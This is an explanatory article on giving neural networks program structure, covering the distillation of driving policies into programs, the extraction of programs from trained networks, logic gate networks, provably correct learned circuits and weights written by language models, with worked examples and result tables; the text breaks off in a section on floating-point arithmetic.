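# Using programmatic or symbolic structure to make neural networks interpretable, verifiable and able to extrapolate

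## What does it mean to give a neural network the structure of a program?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on data. Networks steer robots, classify images and play games well. But their weights seldom correspond to anything an engineer could describe, and a network that works on its training data can fail on inputs that are only slightly different. Here, a program is a function that a person can read as instructions, such as conditions, arithmetic, loops and calls to other functions. Since 2018, some researchers have tried to put the useful behaviour of networks into that form, either by replacing the network with a short program or by building the network so that it computes one. Advocates of this approach hope for models that people can understand and prove correct, that keep working outside their training conditions, and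 that supply better rules for hard search problems.

### Networks, policies and specifications

Most of the networks in this research are ReLU networks. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last operation, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and the final layer leaves out the ReLU. To train the network, a programmer chooses a measure of error, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure does not favour weights that a person could interpret.

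Much of the work concerns policies, which are functions from an agent's observations to its actions. The agent, such as the controller of a simulated car, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes with a reward, and the loop repeats. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. When there are only a few possible actions, a neural policy usually outputs a score for each, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action.

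A programmatic policy does this job in code, normally in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose grammar fixes which programs a learner may produce. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used such a policy to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They narrowed the grammar to what they call a sketch, in which a program is either a controller or "if condition then program else program". A condition compares a weighted sum of sensor readings with zero, or joins two conditions with "and" or "or". The controllers are standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which add up the current error, the accumulated recent error and the latest change in the error, each multiplied by a constant. The search then had to find the conditions and the constants.

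A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and it is stricter than a reward. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that must, with probability at least 0.99, avoid collisions until it reaches its goal. A reward function can subtract points for collisions, but this only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce the 0.99 bound. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification on every input in a stated domain, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried.

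### One rule, written twice

Take a policy with two integer inputs, f1 and f2, and a single rule: if f1 is at least 3 and f2 is at least 2, take action a, and otherwise take action b. As code this is one line:

`return a if f1 >= 3 and f2 >= 2 else b`

Gross shows how ReLU units can compute such a rule exactly. Two units make a step:

`step(f, c) = relu(f - c + 1) - relu(f - c)`

For an integer f below c, both terms are zero. From c upwards the first term exceeds the second by exactly 1, however large f becomes. So the step equals 1 when f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. Write g1 for step(f1, 3) and g2 for step(f2, 2). One unit in the next layer then computes the "and":

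`h = relu(g1 + g2 - 1)`

This is 1 if both steps are 1, and 0 if either is 0. The score for action a is h multiplied by a large weight, say 10, while action b has a constant score of 1. The whole rule takes four units in the first layer and one in the second.

| State (f1, f2) | g1 | g2 | h | Score of a | Score of b | Network takes | Rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | a | a |
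| (3, 1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | b | b |
| (2.5, 2) | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | a | b |

The network and the rule agree on the first two states, as they do on every pair of integers. They disagree at f1 = 2.5, where the step is halfway up its ramp. With these weights, and f2 at 2 or more, the network switches to action a as soon as f1 passes 2.1. Steeper ramps would narrow the zone of disagreement. A different construction, which scores a by the smaller of f1 − 3 and f2 − 2 and gives b a score of zero, would get the decision right on all real numbers, provided that ties go to a. The disagreement therefore comes from this particular translation, which assumes integers, and any guarantee about the written network holds only for integer inputs.

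Now suppose gradient descent had found these weights, but with 0.99 instead of 1 in front of relu(f1 − 3). The two ramps no longer cancel, so g1 rises by 0.01 for each unit of f1 above 3. The policy still decides correctly for all integers from 0 to 10, so no test in that range would expose the error. But in state (14, 1) the score of a reaches 1.1 and beats b, although f2 is too small. The error also violates the specification "never take a when f2 is below 2". Anyone can confirm that the line of code meets this specification, since its condition includes `f2 >= 2`, but checking the network requires working through the weights.

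### Three routes to a program, and an older history

One can train an ordinary network and then search a domain-specific language (DSL) for a program whose outputs stay close to the network's. Verma and colleagues did this for their racing car. The program loses any of the network's behavior that the language cannot express, and this loss is called the representation gap.

Another option is to constrain the network before training so that it can be read as a program whatever values training finds. For instance, a logic gate network uses two-input Boolean gates such as AND and XOR instead of weighted sums, and training selects the gates.

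One can also write the weights directly from a specification, as in the worked example, without training. Compilers have done this for some years, but they need the program in a formal language. In 2026 researchers began using language models to write weights from a description of the task. This is called weight-space programming, a term that *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces to a blog post of 2 November 2026 from MIT's computer science laboratory. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models design and write networks that play small puzzle games, and concluded that these networks were "programs in network form". Of their parameters, 93% were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

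The basic ideas are decades old. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, credit McCulloch and Pitts, and Kleene, with translating rules into threshold units; their own contribution was to train the resulting network. Their system, KBANN, gave each positive condition of a rule a weight of 4 and each negated condition a weight of −4, and set the bias so that a unit switched on only when the whole rule held. One of their rule sets was meant to spot promoters, the stretches of DNA that precede genes. By itself it recognised none of the 53 promoters among 106 examples, but it was a valuable starting point for training. Across two DNA tasks, the refined networks beat six methods that learned from examples alone in almost every comparison. Work in the opposite direction began in the same years. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*,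 extracted rules from trained networks that were nearly as accurate as the networks themselves. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree to imitate it; on four data sets, its trees agreed with their networks on 86 to 96% of test cases. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Programming*, judge that this first wave had limited practical impact. They think the idea is worth reviving because data and computing power have grown, methods for constructing programs automatically have improved, and people now deploy AI where safety matters.

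### The shared premise

All of these routes rest on the idea that a less complex model is more trustworthy. The modern argument comes largely from two overlapping groups, Verma and colleagues and Chaudhuri and colleagues. Osbert Bastani, Jeevana Priya Inala and Armando Solar-Lezama have made a similar case for policies. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, 2021) starts from four complaints about deep networks: they are hard to interpret, they are hard to verify, their training varies so much that the random initial weights can decide whether it succeeds, and they cannot incorporate common-sense knowledge about the task. On this view, a well-designed DSL addresses all four problems.

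The most direct claim is about understanding. A person can read a short program, follow it on any input they choose, and fix the line that is wrong.

The argument for extrapolation is that a restricted language acts as a regulariser, which keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The network with the 0.99 weight fits the integers from 0 to 10 perfectly and goes wrong at 14. A program would need an extra clause to make the same mistake, and a search that prefers short programs would leave that clause out. This argument depends on the right rule being short in the chosen language. If it isn't, preferring short programs pushes the search towards a wrong rule.

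Search rules are another case. Software for combinatorial problems such as scheduling and routing makes many small choices while finding one solution, such as which variable to fix next. A short formula that ranks the options takes little compute to evaluate for each choice, and specialists can inspect it, adjust it and build it into existing solvers. Experiments are needed to tell whether it also ranks the options better than a network would.

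A program with few branches is easier to verify because there are few cases to check, and software engineers already have tools for doing so. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that analysing even simple properties of neural networks is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect the worst cases to take exponentially long.

"Less complex" can mean several things, though, and the claims don't all need the same one. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues obtained for TORCS happens to be simple in every sense:

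- **Parameters.** The program has six distinct constants. The network that guided the search has three layers of 600 units, and a full connection between two layers of that width holds 360,000 weights.
- **Inputs used.** Of 29 sensors the program reads two, the car's position across the track and its engine speed.
- **Length.** It fits on three lines.
- **Cases.** There are two, and they differ only in the engine speed that the controller aims for: 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 elsewhere.

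Networks are hard to verify because they can have so many cases. Each ReLU unit is either at zero or active, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula. The five units in the worked example allow 32 combinations, ten of which can occur on real-valued inputs, whereas the line of code has two outcomes. A layer of 600 units allows too many combinations to list.

In other cases, these measures give conflicting results. Craven and Shavlik compared decision trees for recognising protein-coding DNA. The trees had 155 decision points on average when produced by C4.5, a standard method, and 66 when produced by ID2-of-3, another standard method. But each ID2-of-3 decision point can hold a compound test of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", and counting the symbols in the tests gives 455 for ID2-of-3 against 155 for C4.5. Program length and running time can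 also differ widely when a program has loops, since a few lines can run for a million steps. Length and inputs probably matter most for reading a program and cases for verifying it, so a low parameter count alone doesn't show that either task is easy.

None of these counts measures understanding itself. Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a stand-in because comprehensibility is hard to measure, and Verma and colleagues call interpretability qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment. In their racing experiments, Verma and colleagues also tried removing the sketch, which included ready-made PID controllers, and searching the full policy language. They found no program within the twelve-hour limit that could complete the race. Some of the apparent advantage of programs may therefore come from human engineering knowledge supplied through the sketch.

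Two other methods aim to make an ordinary network trustworthy without changing its structure. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every output a network can produce, or every state a system can reach, from a given set of starting points. If that set contains nothing forbidden, the system is safe for all of those starting points. In adversarial training, an attack searches for the small change to each training input that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the altered inputs. This is meant to make the network harder to fool with such attacks, but the training alone does not prove that it is.

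## How is a trained network turned into a program?

Gradient descent works on a network because its weights are real numbers, and a slight change in a weight changes the output slightly. A program's constants behave the same way, but its structure can only change in discrete steps, so it has no gradient to follow. The number of possible structures also grows exponentially with the program's length. Reward is a poor guide too, because it adds up the results of many decisions, and two programs that differ by one symbol can earn very different totals. Verma and colleagues tried searching for TORCS programs without using a network. Within their twelve-hour limit, they found one that lapped the CG-Speedway-1 track in 2:07, about twice as long as the program they found using a network. On the harder Aalborg track, they found none that could finish the race.

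A trained network makes the search for a program easier by allowing imitation learning. The search looks for a program whose outputs are close to the network's on a set of recorded inputs, rather than one with the highest reward over a whole lap. It can then measure the error on each input separately, without having to work out which of many decisions caused a crash.

### Imitation with DAgger

The obvious way to make a program (the student) imitate a network (the teacher) is to record the teacher's actions and fit the student to the recording. This is called behaviour cloning. But a mistake can take the student to a state that the teacher never visited. The recording doesn't show what to do there, so the student is likely to make more mistakes. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a student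 that errs with probability ε on the teacher's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student to them.
2. Run the student and record the states that it reaches.
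3. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new student to all the data and go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the student that does best in validation.

With enough rounds, the student's extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, so it grows with T instead of T². ε is the error of the best available student on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the programming language cannot express what the teacher does, ε stays large however much data there is. If the teacher cannot recover from the student's mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

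*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared behaviour cloning with DAgger by distilling existing expert networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including linear rules, decision trees and small networks. DAgger produced better policies on both classic control problems and simulated robots.

### Neurally Directed Program Search

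Verma and colleagues built their 2018 method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), on the same idea. Written out in full, their sketch for TORCS amounts to this grammar:

```
P = target - latest reading
I = sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
D = previous reading - latest reading
C = c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B = (weighted sum of sensors + constant > 0), or "B and B", or "B or B"
E = C, or "if B then E else E"
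```

A policy is any expression E. Because an expression can contain other expressions, the grammar allows programs of any size, though the experiments used at most five nested `if`s.

A network already trained on the track with reinforcement learning drives a lap while the algorithm records its sensor readings and actions. The algorithm then builds a pool of programs that imitate the recording, races each one, and starts its search from the program with the highest reward.

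In each later round, the current program first drives a lap. For every set of readings on that lap, the algorithm computes the network's action and adds the readings and action to the data, as in DAgger. It then generates neighbouring programs by replacing the constants in the current program with blanks, deleting some sub-expressions and regrowing them from the grammar, trying short ones first. For example, a lone controller C might become `if B then C else C`.

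The algorithm then fills in the blanks with constants chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the errors of the constants tried so far and uses it to choose which to try next, so it needs no gradient. The neighbour whose outputs are closest to the network's becomes the new program and drives a lap to measure its reward (the "return" in reinforcement learning). If the reward has not improved, the search stops and outputs the previous program. When two programs had lap times within a second of each other, Verma and colleagues kept the one with fewer `if`s.

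On Aalborg, the search produced this steering program, which drove together with the acceleration program described in the previous section. In ordinary notation, with `pos` for the car's position across the track and 0 for the centre line, it reads:

```
steering = 0.97 * (0 - pos)
         + 0.05 * (sum of (0 - pos) over the last five readings)
         + 49.98 * (previous pos - pos)
```

Suppose the car's last five positions were 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so it is drifting away from the centre. The three terms are −0.097, −0.020 and −0.500. They add up to −0.617, which steers the car back, and about four-fifths of that total comes from the third term, which responds to the drift. If the car had stayed at 0.10, the command would have been only −0.122. It is also easy to see from the formula that the car will start to turn only after a bend has moved it off centre, because the formula's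 one sensor gives no information about the road ahead.

### What the program loses on its training track

Verma and colleagues compared lap times on the two training tracks and then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Later papers call the first track G-Track-1.

| Method | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
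| NDPS without `if` | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS without the student's own states | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program takes 13% longer than the network on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg. Most of its performance came from well-tuned PID formulas, while conditions saved only 0.04 seconds on one track and about six seconds on the other. The DAgger step, however, was essential.

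The program is slower than the network partly because it drives differently. On CG-Speedway-1, the network's steering commands had a standard deviation of 0.60, against 0.13 for the program. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained networks with half the usual reward for speed. The networks that learned to finish averaged 1:17 on CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, which was slower than the program, and 2:24 on Aalborg, which was faster than the program. A slow lap therefore does not by itself show that the program is a bad copy of the network. Slower driving also affects how policies cope with unseen tracks.

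The loss in performance varies across other tasks too. Kohler and colleagues found that their students almost always matched the experts on classic control problems, but on average fell well short on simulated robots and Atari games, even with the best imitation method. How the constants are fitted can matter as much as the program's structure. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, a score of −110 counts as solved, and the network of Verma and colleagues scored −84.73. Their program scored −143.86 when Bayesian optimisation chose the constants and −108.06 when an SMT solver did.

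### The representation gap

A longer search cannot close the representation gap, because the language cannot express the missing behaviour. Closing the gap is possible with a richer language, though the programs usually become longer.

Distillation can also lose performance because the program that best imitates the teacher may be a worse policy than another program in the same language. Suppose a teacher steers around an obstacle, going left (+1) half the time and right (−1) the other half, and the language's programs can output only one constant. The constant 0 imitates the teacher best, with a mean squared error of 1, but drives into the obstacle. The constant +1 has an error of 2 and gets past safely. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) calls the whole loss from distillation the "distillation gap" and reports a similar problem in a maze where a four-legged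 robot had to reach one of three goals. The network reached one goal more reliably than the others. The program that imitated it exaggerated this bias, and the robot sometimes walked towards the favoured goal when it should have gone to another.

### PROPEL: moving the teacher closer to the language

NDPS trains its teacher once, with no regard for what the programs can express. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, changed this with an algorithm called PROPEL. They treat the programs as a small set Π inside a much larger space of policies, and borrow a method from optimisation, mirror descent, which alternates two steps. In its simplest version, with J for the cost of a policy and η for the step size, these are:

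```
update:   h = π - η * (gradient of J at π)
project:  new π = the program in Π closest to h
```

A gradient exists only in the larger space, so the update produces a policy outside the set of programs, and the projection maps it back to a program. In practice, PROPEL holds the current program π fixed and trains a network f to correct it. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number that limits the correction. The projection then finds a program that imitates h, as in NDPS, using DAgger to collect the data. Since each h is a program plus a limited correction, it should stay close to what the language can express.

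The paper proves that, over T rounds, the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best program by an amount of order σ√(1/T + p) + b, where σ measures the noise in the gradient, b its bias and p the error of the projection. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term, so they cannot remove the gap left by imprecise program search, although the errors do not accumulate. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong assumption when the policy drives a racing car.

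Verma and colleagues trained on five tracks with 25 random seeds each. The table gives the median of each run's best lap time in seconds, and "crashed" means that more than half the seeds never completed a lap. The scoring differs from the 2018 scoring, so these times are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Track | Hand-written starting controller | Network | NDPS program | PROPEL program | PROPEL decision tree |
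|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 312.92 | 78.82 | 108.25 | 93.67 | 78.33 |
| E-Road | 322.59 | 89.71 | 126.80 | 119.17 | 79.39 |
| Aalborg | 244.19 | 101.06 | 163.25 | 147.28 | 109.83 |
| Ruudskogen | 340.29 | crashed | crashed | 124.58 | 118.80 |
| Alpine 2 | 402.89 | crashed | crashed | 256.59 | 236.01 |

On the first three tracks, PROPEL recovers between a fifth and a half of the time NDPS loses to the network. The decision trees do much better than the PID programs under the same procedure, and on two tracks they are at least as fast as the network. This suggests that much of the remaining lost time is due to the PID language.

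The last two rows should be read more cautiously. An NDPS program cannot succeed where its teacher has crashed, whereas PROPEL started from a hand-written controller that was slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it too failed on several tracks, so its reliability comes partly from the hand-written controller. Qiu and Zhu also tested their own implementation of PROPEL on other control tasks and found no significant improvement over NDPS.

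### Learning a program without a teacher

Qiu and Zhu remove the teacher by giving program structure a gradient. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as a plain controller or an `if`, they keep every option and give each one a weight. The output is the weighted average of the options' outputs, with weights that are positive and add up to 1. They smooth the conditions in the same way. Instead of running one branch, `if B then C else E` computes

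`s * C + (1 - s) * E`

where s rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the quantity tested in B increases. The whole collection of programs, up to a fixed depth, becomes one differentiable function. Reinforcement learning can then train it on reward directly, alternating between the constants and the structure weights. At the end, the algorithm keeps the option with the largest weight at each choice and trains the constants of the resulting program further.

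Qiu and Zhu compared this with imitation on eight control tasks, using the same language and the same smoothed conditions for both kinds of program. The programs trained without a teacher scored higher on all eight, though some margins were tiny. The largest differences came from four simulated walking and running robots, where each score is an average of three runs:

| Task | Neural teacher | Program that imitates it | Program without a teacher |
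|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,752 | 3,672 | 5,178 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 1,646 | 3,535 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,627 | 3,569 | 10,773 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 4,875 | 5,680 |

The HalfCheetah results roughly separate the two sources of loss. Imitation lost 11,058 points, and training without a teacher recovered 7,204 of them using the same language. So at least 65% of the loss came from imitation or the search, and at most 35% came from the representation gap.

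But these programs are harder to read than the racing controllers, because each condition weighs every input variable and, when conditions are smoothed, several branches can contribute to one action. In the maze task, the program also calls four ready-made neural networks for walking up, down, left and right, so a reader can follow how the program combines them but not how they make the robot walk.

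### Extracting a program from inside a network

All of these methods use only a network's inputs and outputs, or no network at all. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's internal states instead. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a small set of numbers, from each step to the next. The paper's method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts the weights to a simpler equivalent set and rounds any within 0.01 of an integer.

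It then examines the hidden states. For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits of memory would produce. MIPS labels the clusters with bits or integers, which turns the network's update rule into a lookup table, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. For binary addition it found:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
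```

Here c and d are the next two digits, b is the carry, a is the digit of the answer, and `^` is exclusive or. This is the column addition taught in school. The simplification step makes the programs much easier to read. With it, the program for adding up the last five numbers stored the numbers and added them, whereas without it the program used starting values such as 198 and 483 and mixed its variables together.

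MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. This comparison is weak evidence about current language models. The benchmark also included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so the success rate of about half applies only to such networks. MIPS extracted a program for binary addition but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no short formula fit it. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters.

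In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) addressed the second problem by designing the network so that a program could be extracted from it. They used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, but restricted it so that each attention head only copies a value from one position to another and each small arithmetic unit takes only a few inputs, typically two. After training, statistical tests identify what each head copies, and symbolic regression finds a formula for each arithmetic unit. When the task is to output the larger of two successive numbers, the extracted code simplifies to `previous + relu(current - previous)`. The programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark, and had small errors on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot handle. The lowest accuracy was 2%, on a simulation of motion in a magnetic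 field. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions limit what the network can compute, and that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

A program extracted from an ordinary transformer may also play no part in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced two attention heads in a language model the size of GPT-2 with small programs, then retrained the whole model to repair the damage. The retrained model behaved exactly as required on the test task, but removing both programs did not change its decisions, so the rest of the model could do the task without them.

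### Language models as program writers

*Code to Control* (2026) also handles structure and constants separately. A language model proposes the controller's structure, and numerical optimisation fits its constants. The language model's proposals replace the step in which NDPS lists neighbouring programs, and the method does not need a hand-made grammar.

*Pixel Code Policy* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that work from camera images, an extension that Verma and colleagues had left for future work. A coding agent receives a few dozen demonstrations of a task, such as 50 examples of folding a garment, and writes a policy as code with a small set of fitted numbers, including colour thresholds and image templates. The agent tests its code on held-out demonstrations and revises it, which guards against merely memorising the examples. But those demonstrations contain only states that the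 demonstrator reached, so testing on them doesn't show how the program behaves after its own mistakes, the problem DAgger was designed to solve.

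## How can a network be built as a program from the start?

Giving a network the structure of a program before training removes the need to extract a program afterward. Extraction can fail because the trained network stores its information in a form that no short program matches. However, building in the structure makes training difficult, since gradient descent cannot make discrete choices such as which gate to use or which units to connect. Some methods make these choices continuous so that gradient descent can optimize them. Weight-space programming avoids the problem by not using gradient descent.

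### Logic gate networks

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues showed how to train a network made only of two-input Boolean gates. There are 2⁴ = 16 such gates, because each gate outputs one bit for each of four input pairs. They include AND, OR and XOR, as well as trivial gates that copy an input or always output 0. The wiring between gates is random and stays fixed, so training determines only which of the 16 gates each unit becomes.

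*Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the two changes that make this possible. Each gate first becomes a formula that also accepts numbers between 0 and 1:

```
AND(a, b) = a*b
OR(a, b)  = a + b - a*b
XOR(a, b) = a + b - 2*a*b
```

If a and b are the probabilities that two independent bits equal 1, these formulas give the probability that the gate outputs 1. Each unit then outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates, much as Qiu and Zhu average over the options in a grammar. The weights come from 16 trainable numbers, z1 to z16, through a formula called a softmax:

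```
p_i    = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_16))
output = p_1*g_1(a, b) + ... + p_16*g_16(a, b)
```

After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which can change the unit's output. For example, a unit that finishes training with a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR outputs 0.4 for inputs 1 and 0, but as a pure AND gate it outputs 0. If many units have mixed weights like these, the finished circuit behaves differently from the network that gradient descent optimised. Researchers call this difference the discretisation gap, and much of the recent work tries to shrink it.

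The inputs must be bits as well. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a thermometer code for numbers, with one bit per threshold, so a value above three of five thresholds becomes 11100. The last layer has one block of gates per class, and the network predicts the class whose block outputs the most 1s.

On CIFAR-10, a standard test with small colour photographs in ten classes, the 2022 networks reached about 62% accuracy. A convolutional version that Petersen and colleagues published in 2024 reached 86% with 61 million gates, while good conventional networks exceed 95%. The convolutional version slides small trees of gates across the image. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes a tree of depth two as two gates that read two inputs each and a third gate that combines their outputs.

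A circuit of 61 million gates is formally a program, and a SAT solver can analyze it directly because every gate has an exact meaning, but it is too large for anyone to read from end to end. For tables of personal data, such as credit or income records, Kresse and colleagues used much smaller circuits, with three layers of 50 to 300 gates.

The newest papers mostly try to loosen the design's restrictions. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) builds on a successor that also learns the wiring and its input thresholds. Larger gates are harder to accommodate because, as *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the number of parameters per gate grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The original method needs a trainable parameter for each possible gate, and there are 256 possible gates with three inputs and 65,536 with four.

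Logic gate networks are also hard to make deep. Deep conventional networks add a layer's input to its output so that information survives many layers, but a gate that outputs a single bit cannot output such a sum. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead connects every gate directly to both the preceding hidden layer and the original input.

### Neural NP4G: learned circuits with proofs

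*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) presents Neural NP4G, which learns far smaller circuits and tries to prove each one correct. It learns relations in family trees and graphs, such as "x has a father" or "a path of at most six edges leads from x to y". A circuit has up to 12 hidden units. The same circuit runs at every object, or every pair of objects, so it doesn't grow with the graph.

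Each hidden unit and each connection has an on-off gate. The gate computes a probability p from a trainable number and is on if p exceeds 0.5. Gradient descent can't train the gate directly, because a slight change in p usually doesn't change the gate's output. Hara and Watanabe therefore use a straight-through estimator, which runs the network with each gate at 0 or 1 but calculates the gradient as if the gate had output p. The gates are already binary during training, so they don't need to be rounded at the end.

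Once a circuit passes its check, the system freezes and stores it, and later circuits can use its output as an input. The first circuit that passed for paths of up to six edges simplifies to

`Reach4(x, y) or (for some z: Reach2(x, z) and Reach4(z, y))`

Here Reach2 and Reach4 are stored circuits for paths of up to two and four edges. The target rule applied them in the opposite order, which gives the same relation.

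The check begins by extracting a formula from the circuit. For each logical case, an algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on every number in the circuit, rounding outwards. One circuit for "has a father" outputs a value between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. The circuit answers "true" when its output is not negative, so it computes exactly "there is a y who is the father of x".

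The checker then compares this formula with the target. For most of the rules, any disagreement on a large graph would also appear on a small piece of it that contains only the objects the formulas refer to. For these rules, checking all the small graphs is therefore enough to show whether the formulas agree on graphs of every size.

Hara and Watanabe made ten attempts at each of 14 tasks. They proved 74 of 100 circuits correct on the primary tasks and 22 of 40 on the auxiliary tasks, which supply relations for reuse. For the relation "sister", six of the ten circuits made no errors on the validation and test data, but they proved only one of those six correct. The other five may also be correct. The checker extracted a formula from each, but each formula contained something the comparison cannot handle, such as a negated relation.

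Over all 14 tasks, 108 circuits made no errors on the test data, and 96 of them were proved correct. At least two of the remaining 12 are wrong. They were meant to recognise vertices with one or two outgoing edges, but they also required at least one vertex in the graph not to be red, so they fail on graphs with only red vertices. The test data did not reveal this fault. Another of the 12 is correct, but a redundant branch had blocked its proof.

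In a smaller experiment, Hara and Watanabe varied the check and fed its counterexamples back into training. With an exact check, this feedback raised the number of correct circuits from five to eight out of ten on one task and from two to five on another. A check that only tested eight small graphs accepted two wrong circuits on the first task. A third check proved general properties, for example that adding an edge never turns a "true" into a "false". It accepted all 20 circuits across the two tasks, and 12 of them were wrong. A rule that always answers "true" also has those properties, so proving this weak specification was less useful here than running a few tests.

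The exact check requires someone to already know the target rule. Hara and Watanabe also chose which stored circuits each task could use. Their results therefore show that gradient descent can find an implementation of a known rule that can be proved correct, but they are little evidence that it can find unknown rules. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't account for rounding by computers.

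### Weights written by a language model

If someone already knows the rule, training is an indirect way to put it into a network. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, the blog post that introduced the term, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks from scratch, without training them or seeing them play. Earlier attempts to generate weights from a request, such as *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues), had trained a special network to do it.

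*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reviews evidence on how written networks compare with trained ones. In a simplified version of Breakout, Astra's written network scored 517.4 points, while a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 25.3. In Asterix, the scores were nearly the same, with 53.2 for the written network and 55.2 for the trained one. In Seaquest, the trained network scored higher, 88.9 to 53.1. Each score comes from 1,000 plays, but only one network was written for each game.

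Maier points out that Astra first devised a program and then translated it into weights. For Breakout, the program was to work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there. The weights were not compared with the same strategy written as ordinary code, which was the obvious comparison to make. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compared the two formats and found that models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights.

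### When running a network amounts to a proof

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network whose weights are written by a program can be proved exact in the rounded arithmetic it uses. They studied 15 networks for tasks with known rules, such as finding the day of the week, routing packets and detecting check in chess. For each network, a language model read a plain-language specification and wrote a short Python program that set every weight.

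Most networks compute in float32, a number format with 24 binary digits of precision. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not the next one. Beyond that point, the order of addition matters:

```
(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218
```

Different chips and software libraries add terms in different orders, so running a network on one machine doesn't generally show what it will compute on another.

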